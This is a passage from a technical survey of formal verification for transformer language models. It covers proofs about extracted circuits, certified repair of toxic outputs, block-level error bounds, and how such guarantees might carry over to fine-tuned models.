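These definitions require a rule for when the skill should be active, such as when a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful abilities usually have no such rule, and they call their work a proof of concept.

### Extracting a circuit and proving what it computes

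In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani starts from a circuit, a small set of components that together perform one task. He treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward parts and output. He keeps only the edges that matter for the task and sets the others to zero.

The main property, projected equivalence, compares only the tokens that matter for the task. For closing a quotation, these are the single and double quotation marks. A circuit F makes the decision

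d(F, x) = the candidate token with the highest output on prompt x,

and projected equivalence holds if d(F, x) matches a short reference program on every prompt in a declared list. The circuit may give other tokens higher outputs and still pass. Somani also proves that irrelevant content doesn't change the decision, that every remaining edge is needed on at least one prompt, and that small changes to the last vector before the output can't change the decision.

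For a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani encodes circuits with three and six edges directly in a solver and proves all four properties on 128 inputs per task. This direct encoding fails at the size of GPT-2 small, where the products of queries and keys make the formulas too hard. He therefore trains the larger model with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax, and a leaky version of ReLU. He then trains it further to replace its 25 normalizations with fixed scales, which raises the loss on web text by only 0.0087. The final loss is 3.206, against 3.134 for a standard model trained the same way.

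Finding a small circuit that is always right was also difficult. A quotation circuit with 17 edges gave the right answer on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. For closing brackets, a nearly identical task, the only circuit that passed all 512 fresh prompts kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

So Somani builds a circuit instead. For quotations, he replaces two heads with programs that use the tokens' identities and positions to choose which tokens to read. The attention weights are then constant for any given prompt, and the products of queries and keys disappear. Next, he trains only the matrices through which these heads read and write. The final circuit has one head and three edges, which run from the embeddings to the first feed-forward part, then to the program head, then to the output.

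The verifier evaluates this circuit on 1,280 prompts with exact fractions, which takes 67 seconds. Enumeration would be enough to compare the decisions, as Somani notes, but the claim about small changes covers infinitely many vectors. Suppose one quotation mark's output leads the other's by 3, and the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights sum to 150. Then changing each entry of the last vector by less than 3/150 = 0.02 can't reverse the decision. This radius, 0.02 in the example, ranges from 0.015 to 0.036 across the 1,280 prompts.

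When a circuit is too hard to encode and changing the model is undesirable, Somani trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to reproduce the circuit's decisions on a limited set of inputs. A solver then compares the surrogate with a proposed program. A program for quotations matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input on which it chose the wrong quotation mark. The bracket program passed the solver's check. A proof about the surrogate applies to the circuit only where the two have been compared exhaustively.

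### Repairing single token positions

Other methods choose the weight change so that it satisfies a guarantee. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers by changing one matrix just before the classification layer. An optimizer searches for a small change that gives each chosen text the right class by a set margin while other chosen texts keep their classes. Each repaired text gets a certified radius, equal to its margin divided by twice the product of the spectral norms of the last two matrices. With a margin of 1 and two norms of 5, the radius is 0.02.

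The same group extended the method to text generation in *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). FORGE finds the point where a generated sentence becomes toxic, according to an automatic classifier, and the token most responsible. It tries the 30 most likely tokens at that position and picks the most likely non-toxic one as the replacement. The optimizer then changes the output matrix W so that the replacement token's output exceeds that of each selected toxic token by at least 0.1. It also requires the preferred tokens at other recorded positions to remain preferred.

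These constraints are exact because the output matrix is the last step. A token's output is its row of W times the vector h that enters this step, and h doesn't depend on W. (The published GPT-2 uses the same matrix as its embedding table, so this holds only if the edit leaves the embedding copy alone.)

Suppose h is (1, 2), the toxic token's row is (1, 1) and the replacement's is (0.5, 1). The outputs are 3 and 2.5, so the toxic token scores higher. The smallest change that puts the replacement 0.1 ahead changes the rows to (0.94, 0.88) and (0.56, 1.12), with outputs 2.7 and 2.8. On another prompt, where h is (2, 1), the same edited rows give 2.76 and 2.24, so the toxic token still scores higher. The guarantee covers only the vectors h that the optimizer used.

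Even there, it doesn't determine the next token, because a token outside the selected set could have the highest output. FORGE therefore regenerates the whole sentence after each edit and keeps the edit only if the toxicity score rises by at most 0.02. With up to 15 repairs per sentence, the permitted increases could total 0.3.

Hsu and colleagues also tried a second editing method, which changes feed-forward layers and gives no margin guarantee for individual tokens. In tests on 1,886 other prompts, the two methods reduced a measure of gender bias by 70 to 99.5 per cent across five models with up to 3 billion parameters. These reductions are not proved, and Hsu and colleagues state that the guarantees cover only the samples used in the repair. They name extending the guarantees to other inputs with the same defect as the next step.

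### Whether real prompts fall inside the region

For the models Z3 can handle, Uddin and colleagues' region contains every text the model can read. For the softmax transformer, the guarantee covers a ball around embedding vectors, and the distance to the nearest different token is about 324 times the certified radius. Uddin and colleagues therefore claim robustness to continuous noise, not to reworded prompts.

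Somani's region is a list of real prompts, so that caveat doesn't apply, but the proof is limited to that list. He leaves out a three-token input on which the solver found a violation. The ball of radius 0.015 surrounds the circuit's last vector. The proof doesn't show that the full model's last vector, which also contains what the deleted parts would have added, lies inside that ball.

WARP's radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired layer. A reworded text is covered if the earlier layers produce a vector within that radius, which anyone can check by running the model on the text. To prove this for all rewordings, a verifier would have to bound the outputs of the earlier layers, which the narrower claim was meant to avoid.

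### What the rest of the model can do

Somani's model provides the clearest evidence that other parts can replace a component. Before he installed the programs, the model still made 1,256 of 1,280 quotation decisions correctly with the two selected heads switched off. Even if someone had proved that these heads close quotations, removing them would have removed the skill on only 24 prompts. After he installed the programs and trained the whole model, it was correct on every prompt, and removing the programs did not change its decisions.

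Freezing all other parameters prevents training from creating a new route around the programs, since the rest of the model doesn't change. The existing route remains, and the frozen model still gives 1,256 correct answers without the programs. Somani therefore doesn't claim that the original model uses the circuit or that the proof covers the full model.

Uddin and colleagues avoid this problem because their proofs cover the complete edited network. If another head restored the skill, the removal proof would fail. Their models are so small because the proofs have to cover the whole network.

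A proof can instead cover many possible behaviours of the deleted parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits which provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, or across a continuous range of activations substituted for the deleted parts. The experiments use vision models.

*Mechanistic Unlearning*, a paper on removing knowledge from language models, reports that an edit's robustness depends strongly on how researchers chose the components to train. Methods that select components mainly for preserving the model's outputs behave differently from methods that look for a mechanism with predictable intermediate states. A proof about a component doesn't show that it was the right one to edit.

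Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, tries to extend a bound on one block to the model's final output. His theorem, which a proof assistant has checked, multiplies each block's error by the sensitivities of all later blocks, like the growth calculation for whole transformers. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, the upper bounds on these sensitivities range from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks he lists.

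Andric also scaled down one feed-forward part in block 15 to make TinyLlama refuse more harmful requests. Refusals rose from none to 3 of 12, and the answers to harmless requests stayed acceptable. On the tested prompts, the edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. If each of the six later blocks had a sensitivity of 160,000, the theorem would allow the final hidden state to change by about 7 × 10³¹. Andric's certificates record errors measured on a fixed set of prompts, and he says they guarantee nothing about other inputs. Uddin and colleagues point out that even a good bound of this kind would show only how far the outputs moved, not whether the model had lost a skill.

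### Checking a component before and after a fine-tune

A differential verifier could check some of these components today. The easiest case is a change to the output matrix alone, as in FORGE. On the same text, both models have the same h, so the difference rule has only its weight-change term and is exact. If h has length at most H, the gap between the outputs of tokens i and j changes by at most

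H × ‖(Wᵢ′ − Wᵢ) − (Wⱼ′ − Wⱼ)‖,

where Wᵢ is token i's row. GPT-2's final normalization limits H to about 27.7 if its learned scale is 1 and its shift is zero. If the changes to the two rows differ by a vector of length 0.05, the gap changes by at most 1.4. The update then can't swap these tokens wherever the base model separates them by more than that, for any prompt whatsoever. FORGE's guarantees cover only recorded positions, so this would add something new.

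The bound may still be too loose for FORGE's actual edits. Hsu and colleagues allow a change to W with a Frobenius norm of up to 150 per sample. If that change is spread evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 rows, each row's change has a norm of 0.67, and the gap between two tokens could change by up to 37. A verifier would then need a tighter region for h, based on the prompts it has to cover.

Fine-tuning earlier layers also changes the input to a component deeper in the model, so the difference between the two versions no longer starts at zero there. The two copies in Uddin and colleagues' encoding could instead be the models before and after the fine-tune, both given the same input. This joins two networks into one, the approach that the first differential verifiers improved on for ReLU networks. Tracking the difference might make it possible to verify larger transformers, but it would need the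 missing rules for attention.

A differential bound could also extend a removal proof to a later fine-tuned model, as it can for a proof about a predicted class, if output A is proven to be below zero by more than the bound. Uddin and colleagues' proofs for the threshold-gate transformer guarantee a margin of only 0.000001, so this would require new proofs with a larger margin, probably on smaller regions.

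For Somani's circuit, repeating the 67-second check on the updated weights is simpler than bounding the difference between the old and new circuits' outputs. But the proof covers only the circuit, so it still holds after a fine-tune that changes only other parts of the model, even if their output now outweighs the circuit's and the full model closes the quotation with the wrong mark.
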